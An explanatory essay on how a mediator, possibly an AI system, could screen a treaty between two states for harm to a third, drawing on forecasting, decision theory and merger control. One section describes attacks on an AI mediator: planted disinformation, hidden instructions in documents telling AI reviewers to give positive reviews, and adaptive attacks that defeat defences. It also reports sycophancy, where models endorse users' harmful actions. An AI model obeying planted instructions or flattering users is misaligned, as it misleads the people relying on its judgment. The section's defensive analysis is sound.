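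This is encouraging for a mediator that knows little about the machine-parts trade. A shows the figures that favour the deal, C shows the figures that count against it, and the mediator sees both. The argument depends on conditions that often fail in secret talks between states:

- C has to know about the deal. If A and B keep the draft secret, C can't reply to it.
- C has to be able to afford a reply. A poor country may have no trade economists to spare, and villagers near an abandoned garrison may have no spokesman at all.
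- C has to have the evidence. It can show its own export contracts, but it can't show A's troop plans.
- The mediator has to be able to verify what each side shows it. Two confident statements about what A's generals intend are still cheap talk.

Outsiders can also disagree with one another. Suppose A might move the four divisions to the border of another neighbour, E, instead of to C's. E then has a reason to tell the mediator that C is in no danger. E may reveal facts that C would have hidden, but it may also exaggerate. A mediator that hears from only one of them will get a distorted picture of the outsiders as a group.

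Rivalry can also help the mediator gather new evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two people who each make one side's case may investigate more thoroughly than one impartial person. Suppose the mediator can reward investigators only when their findings change its decision. An investigator who has found evidence of harm then has little reason to look for evidence of benefits, because the two might cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. If one investigator looks for harm and another for benefits, each has a reason to keep looking. But each may also hide evidence that hurts their own case.

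AI systems can play these roles cheaply. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

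However, both debaters had the whole story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. If the mediator assigned one model to argue for A and another to argue for C, only A's model might have access to A's military plans. C's model could find contradictions in what A had submitted, but it couldn't quote a document A had withheld.

### Paying experts who care about the decision

A mediator could also pay experts for accurate forecasts. The usual payments, based on rules like the Brier score, encourage honesty only if the expert doesn't care what the mediator decides. Boutilier (2011) explains how to adjust these payments for an expert who does care in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*.

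In his example, a mayor has to decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. Suppose the mayor will choose the hall if the forecast is 20% or more, and the forecaster believes the chance is 10%. The mayor pays her

100 × (1 − (f − o)²) dollars

where f is her forecast and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She expects $91 if she says 10% and $90 if she says 20%, so lying costs her $1. If the owner would give her $50 for the booking, she will lie.

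Boutilier proposes compensating her for what she would lose by being honest. The mayor promises her an extra $50 if the ceremony takes place in the park. She then gets $50 either way, and the remaining $1 gives her a reason to tell the truth.

This works perfectly only if the mayor knows what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If it is worth $60, she still gains $10 when the mayor chooses the hall, while a lie costs her only $1. The mayor could multiply the accuracy payment by 20, so that the lie costs $20. But if the forecaster believed the chance of rain was 15%, saying 20% would cost her only $5, and she would still lie. Boutilier proves that although the mayor can't guarantee honesty in such cases, he can limit how far the forecaster's report departs from her belief.

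A mediator could use this method with a consultant who hopes for future work from A. It would be much less useful with C's government, because no payment is likely to outweigh the survival of the state. The method also depends on scoring forecasts against what happens. The mayor will find out whether it rained wherever he holds the ceremony, but a mediator that stops the deal can't score a forecast that the deal would have harmed C.

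### What is different when the reader is an AI system

An AI mediator has some advantages over a human one. It can compare thousands of pages for contradictions, put the same question to A in 50 different ways, and repeat both checks every time A and B change the draft. But it also has weaknesses that parties can exploit and that human readers lack or have to a lesser degree.

#### Text planted for the system to find

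A party that knows the mediator searches the internet can publish material for it to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much less of this. In their test, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. They suggest the problem arises mainly when a search on an obscure subject finds few reliable sources. The two studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap between their results.

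If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the mediator is vulnerable to misinformation. Many reliable journalists write about major wars, but few web pages discuss whether machine makers in B could replace suppliers in C, so a handful of planted articles could make up most of what a search finds.

#### Instructions hidden in documents

Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they read as text, and they don't always keep the two apart. Someone can therefore put an instruction in a document in the hope that the model will follow it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported in *"Positive Review Only"* that 17 research papers from 14 institutions told AI reviewers to praise the work, in text that software could read but people wouldn't normally see.

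A or B could do the same in an annex to the draft, and so could C in its objections. Developers have built defences, but when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published ones against attackers who adapted their methods to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of the 12 had originally reported success rates near zero. Newer defences may be stronger, but a mediator between states should expect attackers with far more money and time than academic researchers have.

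The mediator's operators can limit the damage even without a perfect defence. They can convert every submission to plain text that a person can inspect. One model can then extract facts from the text, and a separate model, which never sees the original document, can make the forecasts. A hidden order to approve the deal would have to appear in the list of facts to reach the forecasting model, and someone might notice it there, but a false troop number could still get through.

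#### Persuasive but false evidence

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on web pages that disagreed about controversial questions. The models relied heavily on how closely a page's text matched the question and largely ignored features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A party could therefore gain more by writing a page that directly answers the mediator's likely question than by doing careful research.

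That study used older models. Teaching a newer model to look for references could create a different problem, because a party can use a language model to write a false report with tables, footnotes and an appendix. Professional presentation used to be weak evidence that somebody had worked hard on a study, but anyone can now produce it in minutes, so the mediator should give it almost no weight.

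#### Agreeing with the user

Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. People who received flattering answers rated them as better, which gives developers a commercial reason not to correct the tendency.

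The mediator's users are the diplomats of A and B, who may talk to it every day for months, while C may submit one written objection. If A's diplomats keep saying that the troops pose no threat to anyone, a sycophantic mediator may gradually adopt their view without any new evidence. The operators could reduce this risk by having a fresh copy of the model make the forecasts from the written evidence, without seeing the conversations. The mediator could also be biased in other ways, and whether outsiders can check for bias is a separate problem.

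### Protecting the evidence

The most direct protection is evidence that neither side controls. Every sale from C to A should appear in both C's export records and A's import records, so the mediator can compare them. Shipping costs and delays cause some differences, but a figure that one government has invented should stand out. Satellite images can show whether A has built new barracks near C. These sources are much better for checking trade and troop positions than intentions. To learn about C's fears and A's plans, the mediator still has to rely mostly on what each government says.

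Outsiders also need someone to speak for them. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva already helps poorer countries with trade disputes at reduced fees, and a similar fund could pay for C's economists and military analysts. In the consultants example, funding five studies instead of one would have removed the bias in the midpoint.

If A and B won't let C see the draft, the mediator could appoint a representative who may read it and argue for C without revealing its contents. British courts use special advocates in a similar way in cases involving secret evidence. The advocate usually can't discuss that evidence with the person he represents, which makes errors harder to find. Similarly, C's representative could object to the troop clause but couldn't ask C's generals how they would respond to it.

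Random audits can discourage lies about facts that someone can check. Suppose a lie gains A 10 if nobody catches it and costs A 40 if someone does. If p is the chance of an audit, and audits always expose lies, lying pays only if

10 × (1 − p) > 40 × p

which is true when p is below 20%. The mediator could therefore check a random quarter of A's claims instead of all of them. In Gujarat, the researchers had the power to choose the auditors and change their pay. A mediator's main penalty is to withdraw its help, and that may not worry two governments that could find another mediator.

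Tests with altered evidence can show how easily a party could mislead the mediator. Before the talks, the mediator's operators could run it on made-up deals in which they know which documents are false. During the talks, they could give one copy of the system the file without a report that A paid for, another the file with the names of A and C swapped, and a third the file with A's claims in plainer language. If the estimated risk of serious harm to C rises from 5% to 12% when the operators remove a report that contained no new facts, the system was responding to the way A presented its case.

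The operators would need to keep some of these tests secret, since a party that knew them could prepare evidence that passes. The tests would need to include omissions as well as falsehoods. In one made-up deal, A's file might contain export figures, maps and a long report on border trade, but no transport orders for the six divisions leaving B's border. A good mediator would notice the gap and ask A for the orders before making a forecast.

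## Deciding on an uncertain forecast

After testing the evidence, the mediator has some idea of how likely the deal is to seriously harm outsiders, but it still has to decide whether to let the deal through. It could wrongly allow a deal that seriously harms outsiders (a false pass) or wrongly stop one that wouldn't have seriously harmed them (a false block).

### When the probability is known

Suppose a false pass costs 100 and a false block costs 20, because A and B lose the peace and trade that a harmless deal would have brought. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of serious harm, then

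expected loss from passing = 100 × p

expected loss from blocking = 20 × (1 − p)

With a 5% chance of harm, passing has an expected loss of 5 and blocking 19, so the mediator should let the deal through. With a 40% chance, the figures are 40 and 12, so it should block. The two are equal when 100p = 20 − 20p, which gives

threshold = 20 / (20 + 100) ≈ 0.17

For any pair of costs, the threshold is the cost of a false block divided by the sum of the two costs:

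| Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false block | Block if the probability of serious harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so decision-makers don't have to put an absolute number on the harm of a border war. They only need to say how many harmless deals they would give up to prevent one harmful deal. If allowing a harmful deal counts as a loss of 100 and blocking a harmless one as a loss of 20, the answer is five.

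Suppose there is a 50% chance that A and B would sign without the mediator, whether or not the deal is harmful. Refusing to help then prevents only half the harm and sacrifices only half the benefit, so the threshold stays at 0.17. But the decision matters less, because with a 40% chance of harm, refusing reduces the expected loss by 14 instead of 28. If the mediator could have persuaded A to accept a better troop clause by staying in the talks, refusing also gives up that improvement, which raises the threshold.

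### Whose gains and losses count

A's government may think that losing a harmless peace deal is as bad as harming C, which puts the threshold at 0.5. C's government may put the harm of a false pass at 500, which lowers the threshold to about 0.04. If both accept that the risk is 0.12, A will want the mediator to pass the deal and C will want it blocked. Better forecasting can't settle this disagreement, because the governments differ on how bad each error would be.

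A and B shouldn't decide alone how much weight to give a false pass relative to a lost peace deal, since most of the harm from a false pass falls on other people. The mediator's developer could decide, but C has little reason to accept a company's judgment of how to weigh C's safety against peace deals. Whoever chooses the weights should publish them before the talks, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a particular draft.

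They also have to decide whether gains to A and B can make up for losses to outsiders. The formula implicitly allows this. Suppose that of the 20 lost in a false block, 15 would have gone to A and B and 5 to outsiders, such as people in C who trade across the old front line. If the mediator counts only outsiders, the threshold falls to 5/105, or about 0.05, and the mediator blocks a deal with a 12% risk of serious harm that it would otherwise have passed.

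There is a good argument for counting the effects on everyone. A deal that prevents a war may save thousands of lives in A and B, and it would be strange to ignore those lives because their governments signed. But C didn't agree to bear the risk, and a mediator that has promised to prevent serious harm to outsiders can't keep that promise by benefiting someone else.

Canadian merger law used to allow this kind of offsetting. When Superior Propane bought its main rival, the Competition Tribunal accepted that customers would pay more but allowed the merger because the firms' savings exceeded the harm the Tribunal counted. The International Center for Law & Economics notes in its comments on Canada's new draft guidelines that amendments passed in 2023 and 2024 removed this defence (ICLE, 2026).

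Even a mediator that accepts offsetting should be sceptical of the gains that A and B claim. *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely to Deliver Them* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2026) shows how the choice of which mergers to propose can work against the public, and the same could happen with treaties. Suppose A and B sign only if they gain at least 10 between them, and the real benefits of peace are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If a deal takes nothing from C, they will sign only when the real benefits are at least 10, so the benefits of signed deals average 15. If a deal also transfers 10 from C to them, they will sign whatever the real benefits are, so the average is only 10. Among the deals that reach the mediator, those that hurt C therefore need the largest benefits to justify them but have smaller ones on average.

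### When the probability is a range

In the earlier example of A's troops, the mediator's best estimate was 0.12, with a range of 0.04 to 0.27. For simplicity, we treat these as probabilities that the deal itself causes serious harm.

The mediator should first check whether the range matters. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes between an option that is at least as good under every probability in a set and one that is merely better in its worst case. If the range were 0.04 to 0.15, passing would be better at every point in it, and anyone who accepted the range and the costs would have to agree. Here the threshold of 0.17 falls inside the range, so passing is better at some points and blocking at others. Three well-known rules then give different answers:

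| Rule | Pass | Block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected loss, using the best estimate | 12 | 17.6 | Pass |
| Smallest worst-case expected loss | 27 | 19.2 | Block |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 12.4 | 15.2 | Pass |

#### Expected loss

The first rule treats the best estimate, 0.12, as the true probability. The expected loss is 100 × 0.12 = 12 from passing the deal and 20 × 0.88 = 17.6 from blocking it, so the mediator passes it.

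This is the only one of the three that uses the 0.12, and if the mediator makes many decisions with reliable probabilities, it will lose less on average this way than by any other method. But the mediator should use the average of the probabilities it considers plausible, weighted by how likely each one is, and this may differ from its best estimate. If 0.04, 0.12 and 0.27 are equally likely, the average is 0.143 and the mediator should still pass the deal. If 0.27 is twice as likely as each of the others, the average is 0.175 and the mediator should block it. The mediator can't easily dismiss the 0.27, because the errors in the forecast's steps may be correlated.

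#### The worst expected loss

Under the second rule, the mediator evaluates each option at the probability that makes its loss largest. For passing the deal, that probability is 0.27 and the loss is 27. For blocking it, the probability is 0.04, because blocking is most wasteful when the deal is safe, and the loss is 20 × 0.96 = 19.2. The mediator blocks the deal because 19.2 is the smaller loss.

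*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, by Gilboa and Schmeidler, gives the standard theory behind this rule. A decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions, values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set, and picks the option with the highest value.

A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows why someone would think this way. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black would both need a chance below 50%. But if people think the share of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and they judge each bet by its worst case, the second urn gives either colour a 40% chance and the first urn gives it 50%.

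Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose this way if their preferences satisfy certain conditions. One, called uncertainty aversion, is that if someone likes two options equally, they like a mixture of the two at least as much, because it can act as a hedge. Another is that mixing both options with the same certain outcome never changes which one the person prefers.

The rule is useful to a mediator that can't defend any single figure. But it assesses one option at a probability of 0.27 and the other at 0.04, and both can't be right. It also ignores how likely the worst case is. With a bottom figure of 0.04, the mediator will block whenever the top figure is above 0.192, even if it thinks the true risk is almost certainly near 0.05. C therefore only has to make a high figure seem possible, which is easier than convincing the mediator that harm is likely.

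#### The greatest regret

The third rule compares each option with the one the mediator would have chosen if it had known the probability. Regret is the expected loss from the option it chose minus the expected loss from the better option.

If the mediator passes the deal, its regret is greatest when the probability is 0.27. The expected loss is then 27 from passing and 20 × 0.73 = 14.6 from blocking, so the regret is 12.4. If it blocks the deal, its regret is greatest when the probability is 0.04. The expected loss is then 19.2 from blocking and 4 from passing, so the regret is 15.2. The mediator passes the deal because passing has the smaller maximum regret.

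With only these two options, the rule compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold. The midpoint is 0.155, just below the threshold of 0.167. If the top of the range were 0.30 instead of 0.27, the midpoint would be 0.17 and the mediator would block. This rule therefore also ignores the best estimate and depends on the ends of the range, though it gives both ends equal weight.

The economist Charles Manski has done much to develop this approach for public policy. Manski (1996) argues in *Treatment under Ambiguity* that planners usually know too little about how people will respond to a policy to calculate the best choice. Manski (2025) objects in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that researchers often get a precise answer by making strong assumptions, or by studying a group that differs from the one the policy will affect. He prefers to report the range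 of answers that credible assumptions support, and then choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. This rule is attractive for the mediator because it measures both mistakes by how much better the alternative would have been.

It has an awkward property, however. Adding an option that the mediator would never choose can change its decision. Suppose it could also block the deal and publish the draft. If the deal was harmless, this would cost 28, because A and B would feel betrayed. If the deal was harmful, it would bring a gain of 40, because C could prepare for other threats that the draft revealed. The greatest regrets are now:

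| Option | Greatest regret without the option to publish | Greatest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Block | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Block and publish | – | 21.3 |

The mediator won't publish, because publishing has the largest regret. But having that option raises the regret of passing when the risk is 0.27, so the mediator blocks a deal it would otherwise have passed.

The mediator could reduce its greatest expected regret further, to about 6.8, by using a lottery that blocks the treaty with a probability of 45%. A health service can similarly divide its patients between two treatments, and it also learns which works better. But A and B have only one treaty, and A, B and C would all be unhappy if the mediator decided at random.

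#### Choosing between the rules

The losses assigned to a false pass and a false block can matter more than the choice of rule. If the loss from a false pass is 500 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.038, below the whole range, and all three rules lead the mediator to block the deal. If the loss is 100 for a false pass and 50 for a false block, the threshold rises to 0.33, above the whole range, and all three rules lead it to pass the deal. The mediator should check how its decision changes under several reasonable pairs of losses before choosing a rule.

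When the rules still give different answers, the mediator's choice should depend on where the best estimate comes from. If 0.12 came from a forecasting system with a long record on similar questions, the mediator should use it and follow the first rule. If it is the product of three guesses, as in this example, 0.12 is not much more credible than 0.16, and the different answers show that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

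### Blocking has risks too

Some people would give C the benefit of the doubt. A strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A mediator that followed this principle would block the deal unless A and B proved it safe.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best case for this principle before rejecting it. He compares precaution to insurance. Societies spend heavily to reduce the risk of terrorist attacks, and this can be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. The same reasoning could justify giving up some harmless treaties to avoid one that leads to an invasion of C.

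But Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates risks. Blocking the deal leaves C exposed to a war between A and B, so a principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both passing and blocking the deal.

The worst-case rule avoids this paralysis because the mediator compares the worst expected loss from each option and picks the smaller. But it works only if the mediator has counted the risks of blocking. Suppose the figure of 20 left out the chance that A and B go to war if the deal fails. If that chance could be as high as 25% and war would add a loss of 80, the worst expected loss from blocking rises from 19.2 to 39.2. The worst expected loss from passing is still 27, so under the same rule the mediator should let the deal through.

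The remaining case for precaution is better expressed in the losses assigned to errors. If an invasion of C would be irreversible, the loss for a false pass should be much higher than 100. The mediator can then explain why it is being careful about this deal, and A can dispute the figure.

### Screening a hundred deals

Nobody can tell from a single deal whether a mediator screens well. Suppose it handles 100 deals, of which 10 would seriously harm outsiders, and its screen flags 80% of the harmful deals and 20% of the others. It then flags 26 deals, 8 harmful and 18 harmless, and passes 74, of which 2 are harmful.

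More than two-thirds of the deals it blocks would have been harmless. That may sound like failure, but with costs of 100 and 20 the mistakes cost 2 × 100 + 18 × 20 = 560. Letting every deal through would have cost 1,000 and blocking every deal 1,800. The results depend heavily on how common harmful deals are and how accurate the screen is:

| Harmful deals in 100 | Harmful deals caught | Harmless deals wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged deals that are harmful | Harmful deals passed | Cost with the screen | Cost of passing everything |
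|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 21.2 | 8% | 0.4 | 432 | 200 |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 26 | 31% | 2 | 560 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 80% | 20% | 38 | 63% | 6 | 880 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 42 | 14% | 4 | 1,120 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 18 | 50% | 1 | 280 | 1,000 |

If only 2 deals in 100 are harmful, using the screen does more damage than letting every deal through, because it stops almost 20 harmless deals to prevent fewer than two harmful ones. A flagged deal then has an 8% chance of being harmful, well below the 17% threshold, so the mediator shouldn't block it because of the flag alone. This screen is worth using only if more than about 5% of deals are harmful. A less accurate screen, which catches 60% of harmful deals and wrongly flags 40% of harmless ones, isn't worth using even when 10% of deals are harmful.

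Nobody knows what share of treaties seriously harm outsiders, so even a mediator with a well-tested screen couldn't estimate how often its flags would be right. The share among treaties brought to the mediator could also change once governments know about the screen. States planning something harmful might avoid the mediator, or they might seek it out because its approval would reassure their neighbours.

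The table also shows how much a pass lowers the risk to C. In the second row, the risk of serious harm falls from 10% before screening to 2 in 74, or 2.7%, after a pass. If the mediator told outsiders that it screens out harmful deals, it would be wrong about 2 of the 74 deals it passed.

### What merger control shows

Competition authorities make a similar decision when two large firms want to merge. They predict whether the merger will raise prices, and they can try to stop it or require changes, such as the sale of a factory. The firms' customers are outsiders who don't sign the merger agreement but would pay any higher prices.

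An authority can start with a simple measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If five firms each have 20% of a market, the index is 2,000, and if two of them merge, it rises to 2,800. Under the American guidelines of 2010, authorities presumed that a merger was likely to be harmful if it raised the index by more than 200 points to above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered these thresholds to 100 and 1,800.

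Authorities can also simulate a merger. Economists estimate how readily customers switch between products, assume some form of competition between the firms, and calculate the prices after the merger. These simulations resemble the trade models, but economists have checked many of them against what later happened to outsiders.

#### Predicted and actual prices

The Swedish painkiller market provided a fairly clean test, because the simulation was made during the investigation. Bjornerstedt and Verboven's *Does Merger Simulation Work?* reports that the simulation predicted a 34% price increase by the merging firms. Their prices rose by 42%, or by 35% relative to a comparison group.

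Other simulations have done worse. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) compares a standard simulation with a model that uses machine learning to infer how firms set prices. The standard simulation predicted an average price rise of 6.66%, mainly because it predicted rises of up to 40% in markets that were close to becoming monopolies. The newer model predicted 2.16%. When both were compared with actual prices after the merger, the newer model had a mean squared error of 67 and the standard simulation had one of 366.

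The largest check so far, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), covers 101 mergers among makers of packaged consumer goods. The predicted price changes were typically larger than the actual ones, but full simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than rules based on market shares did. A forecast that is usually too high can therefore still be useful for screening, because it may put the most harmful cases near the top of the list. The mediator could correct for a constant exaggeration by raising its threshold, if it had enough past deals to know how large the exaggeration was.

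All 101 mergers went ahead, so the check leaves out those that authorities blocked. Some of the blocked mergers might have raised prices as much as the simulations predicted. A test of the mediator on the treaties it had passed would also leave out those it had not.

*Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) collects nearly 1,000 price predictions from the European Commission's merger decisions. The merging firms didn't consistently predict smaller price rises than the Commission, although it was in their interest to do so. When both sides estimated customers' behaviour from data, their predictions tended to converge. The study doesn't compare the predictions with later prices, so the two sides could have agreed on figures that were wrong. Still, the results suggest that a mediator could reduce distortion by requiring A and C to estimate elasticities from the same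 trade data.

#### How strict the authorities are

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, studied how American authorities decide whether to challenge a merger when their forecasts are uncertain. In their model, an authority begins with an expectation based on market shares, gets imprecise information about the merger from its investigation, and challenges the merger if it expects prices to rise by more than some threshold. The latest estimate of this threshold is between 4.8% and 6.3%.

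The June 2024 version of the study, whose main estimate of the threshold was higher, at 8.3%, covers 130 product markets affected by 50 large deals. Prices changed little on average, but a quarter of the mergers lowered them by more than 2.3% and a quarter raised them by more than 5.3%. The authorities' predictions had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so a merger they expected to raise prices by 3% could easily have raised them by 6% or not at all.

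Bhattacharya and colleagues then calculated what stricter thresholds would do, counting any merger that raises prices as harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful mergers among those allowed | Effect on the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (the 2024 estimate) | About three-fifths | They rarely block a merger that would have lowered prices |
| 5% | About half | They challenge almost three times as many mergers, still with few wrong blocks |
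| 0% | About a quarter | They challenge nearly two-thirds of mergers, and about 15% of those they block would have lowered prices |

On these estimates, the authorities could be stricter without stopping many mergers that help customers, and the main drawback would be the extra work. But the estimates are based on only ten challenged mergers, so the threshold is quite uncertain. The calculation also assumes that firms would keep proposing the same mergers.

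#### Which mistake is worse

That assumption is central to the debate. An article by Selcukhan Unekbas and others, summarised in Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is ‘too permissive’ or too strict*, argues that strict screening has drawbacks nobody sees. Firms never propose some deals and restructure others to avoid trouble, and neither shows up in the number of mergers that authorities prohibit. That number also leaves out a benefit, since some of the deals never proposed would have been harmful.

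ICLE's *False Positives, Real Casualties* goes further, claiming that several recent challenges by American, European and British authorities destroyed significant economic value, and that regulators were wrong to discount the cost of false blocks. But ICLE campaigns for less intervention, and a few selected cases can't show how common such mistakes are. In *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025) used simulated mergers, so they could know which ones were harmful. They found that the stricter 2023 guidelines would miss fewer harmful mergers but flag many more harmless ones, and that a rule based only on the change in the index might do better. Their results depend on how closely the simulated mergers resemble real ones.

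By contrast, *What can merger retrospectives tell us?*, a review of European cases by Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell, found that prices did not rise on average after mergers in which authorities had required changes. This suggests that an authority can often avoid choosing between the two mistakes by changing the deal. The mediator could do the same by asking A to keep the returning divisions away from C.

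The answers differ partly because the definitions of harm differ. False passes are very common if any price rise counts as harm, but many of them no longer count as false if only a rise above 5% does. A mediator that didn't define "serious harm" in advance would face the same dispute over every treaty it passed. It would also have less evidence, because shops record millions of prices before and after a merger, and nothing comparable exists for C's safety.

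### When to wait for more evidence

The mediator can also postpone its decision and investigate further. This is worthwhile only if the results could change the decision and the delay wouldn't do too much harm.

Suppose it is about to pass the deal at a probability of 0.12, with an expected loss of 12. An investigation with the same accuracy as the screen would catch 80% of harmful deals and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 deals like this one, it would miss 24 of the 120 harmful deals and wrongly flag 176 of the 880 harmless ones. If the mediator followed the results, the average loss would be

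(24 × 100 + 176 × 20) / 1,000 ≈ 5.9

The investigation therefore reduces the expected loss by about 6.1. If each month of waiting carries a 1% chance of a war between A and B that would cause a loss of 300, each month of delay adds an expected loss of 3. An investigation that took more than two months would then add more expected loss than it prevented.

The same investigation would be useless if the initial probability of harm were 1%. A warning would raise it only to about 4%, and the mediator would still approve the deal. If the initial probability were 60%, a reassuring result would lower it only to 27%, and the mediator would still block the deal. With this accuracy, the results can change the decision only if the initial probability is between about 5% and 44%.

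When the mediator has only a range, it should look for evidence that could move the whole range to one side of the threshold. Suppose A tears down the barracks near C's border, and the mediator lowers its estimate that A will redeploy troops there from 0.6 to 0.2, plus or minus 0.15. If the later steps are unchanged, the best estimate becomes 0.04 and the top of the range falls to 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.13. The whole range is now below the 0.17 threshold, so the mediator would pass the deal under all three rules.

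Sometimes no such evidence exists, because A's government hasn't decided where its troops will go. The mediator then has to use one of the rules, reject the draft, or approve it provisionally (discussed in the next section). While the mediator waits, the armies stay on the border, just as they would if it had blocked the deal. The mediator should therefore tell A, B and C at the start what evidence it needs, when it will stop waiting, and what it will do if the evidence doesn't arrive. Without a deadline, C could stop the deal by raising one new doubt after another, and A and B might lose patience and sign a draft that the mediator could have improved.

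## Rules that depend less on forecasts

A mediator that can't justify an estimate of the risk to C could instead screen the deal by features that anyone can observe. For example, it could check whether A will raise tariffs on C's goods or move troops toward C's border, and allow the deal if A will do neither. This wouldn't require predicting what C's government will do. But such a rule protects C only if the observable features are closely related to the harm.

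### Holding trade with outsiders fixed

Trade theory offers a rule with a proof behind it. A customs union is a group of countries that abolish tariffs among themselves and charge a common tariff on everyone else's goods. Kemp and Wan (1976), in *An elementary proposition concerning the formation of customs unions*, showed that any group of countries can form one without hurting outsiders and still gain from it. According to *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, a survey of the field, Kemp had stated the result in 1964 and Michihiro Ohyama had published a proof in 1972. The argument has four steps:

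1. The members fix their combined trade with the rest of the world at its level before the union, good by good. Outsiders then buy and sell the same quantities at the same prices, so they neither gain nor lose.
2. The members abolish all barriers between themselves. Together they could still produce and consume exactly what they did before, so they can't be worse off as a group, and they will usually find something better.
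3. They set the common tariff at the level that makes their own firms and households choose to trade the fixed quantities with outsiders.
4. If one member would lose, for example because it no longer collects tariffs on its partner's goods, the others compensate it.

The machine parts example shows why the third step matters. C can make any number of parts for 100 each. B's first part costs 110 to make, and B's factories supply four more parts for every 1 the price rises above 110. Buyers in A take 100 parts a year at a price of 120, and one more for every 1 the price falls.

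| | Before the deal | A drops its tariff on B's parts only | A also cuts its tariff on C's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's tariff on C's part | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Price in A | 120 | 120 | 112 |
| C's sales | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| B's sales | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Gain to A and B together | – | −600 | 40 |

If A keeps its tariff on C's parts at 20, C loses 40 sales. A's treasury loses 800 in tariff revenue and B's factories gain only 200, so A and B together lose. If A instead cuts the tariff to 12, C sells as many parts as before at the same price, and A and B still gain a little.

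The proof rests on several assumptions. *Free Trade, Customs Unions, and Transfers* (Konishi, Kowalczyk and Sjöström, 2003) assumes that firms and consumers take prices as given and that governments can pay one another compensation. It also notes that holding trade fixed may require taxes or subsidies on the members' exports. Some assumptions can be relaxed. The survey describes a version for free trade areas, in which each member keeps its own tariffs on outsiders, and *The Kemp-Wan Proposition under Increasing Returns to Scale and Oligopolistic Competition* (Kemp and Shimomura) extends the result to markets with a few large firms.

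The original theorem also assumes that outsiders don't change their tariffs. Richardson (1995), in *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem*, gives an example in which outsiders set the tariffs that are best for themselves against the union, and its members can't gain. Kemp and Shimomura (2001), in *A Second Elementary Proposition Concerning the Formation of Customs Unions*, prove that the theorem's conclusions still hold when some outsiders set their tariffs this way. A mediator shouldn't assume that the parties will gain if C is likely to retaliate.

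### Using the theorem as a screening rule

To calculate the tariff of 12, A had to know how B's factories and A's own buyers respond to prices. These responses, called elasticities, make trade forecasts very uncertain, and a mediator that fixed the tariff in advance would still depend on such a forecast. A could avoid relying on one by adjusting the tariff as sales figures arrive, or by letting in 100 of C's parts each year free of duty. Those parts would then cost 100 each, less than any part from B, whatever the elasticities.

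The rule also compares C's sales with past sales, not with what they would have been without the deal. If they would have grown to 110 next year, C loses ten sales under a deal that holds them at 100.

Market shares are a poor substitute for quantities. In the last column of the table, C's share of A's imports falls from 100% to 93%, although C has lost nothing. Winters (1997), in *Regionalism and the Rest of the World*, criticises commentators who apply the theorem using market shares, and argues that outsiders' welfare depends more closely on how much they themselves import. Even a real loss of sales can matter little. *The effects of preferential trading arrangements* explains that an outsider loses income when the export price was above the cost of production, or when lower output raises the cost of everything else the industry makes. If neither is true, the workers and materials that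 produced the lost exports are worth as much in other uses.

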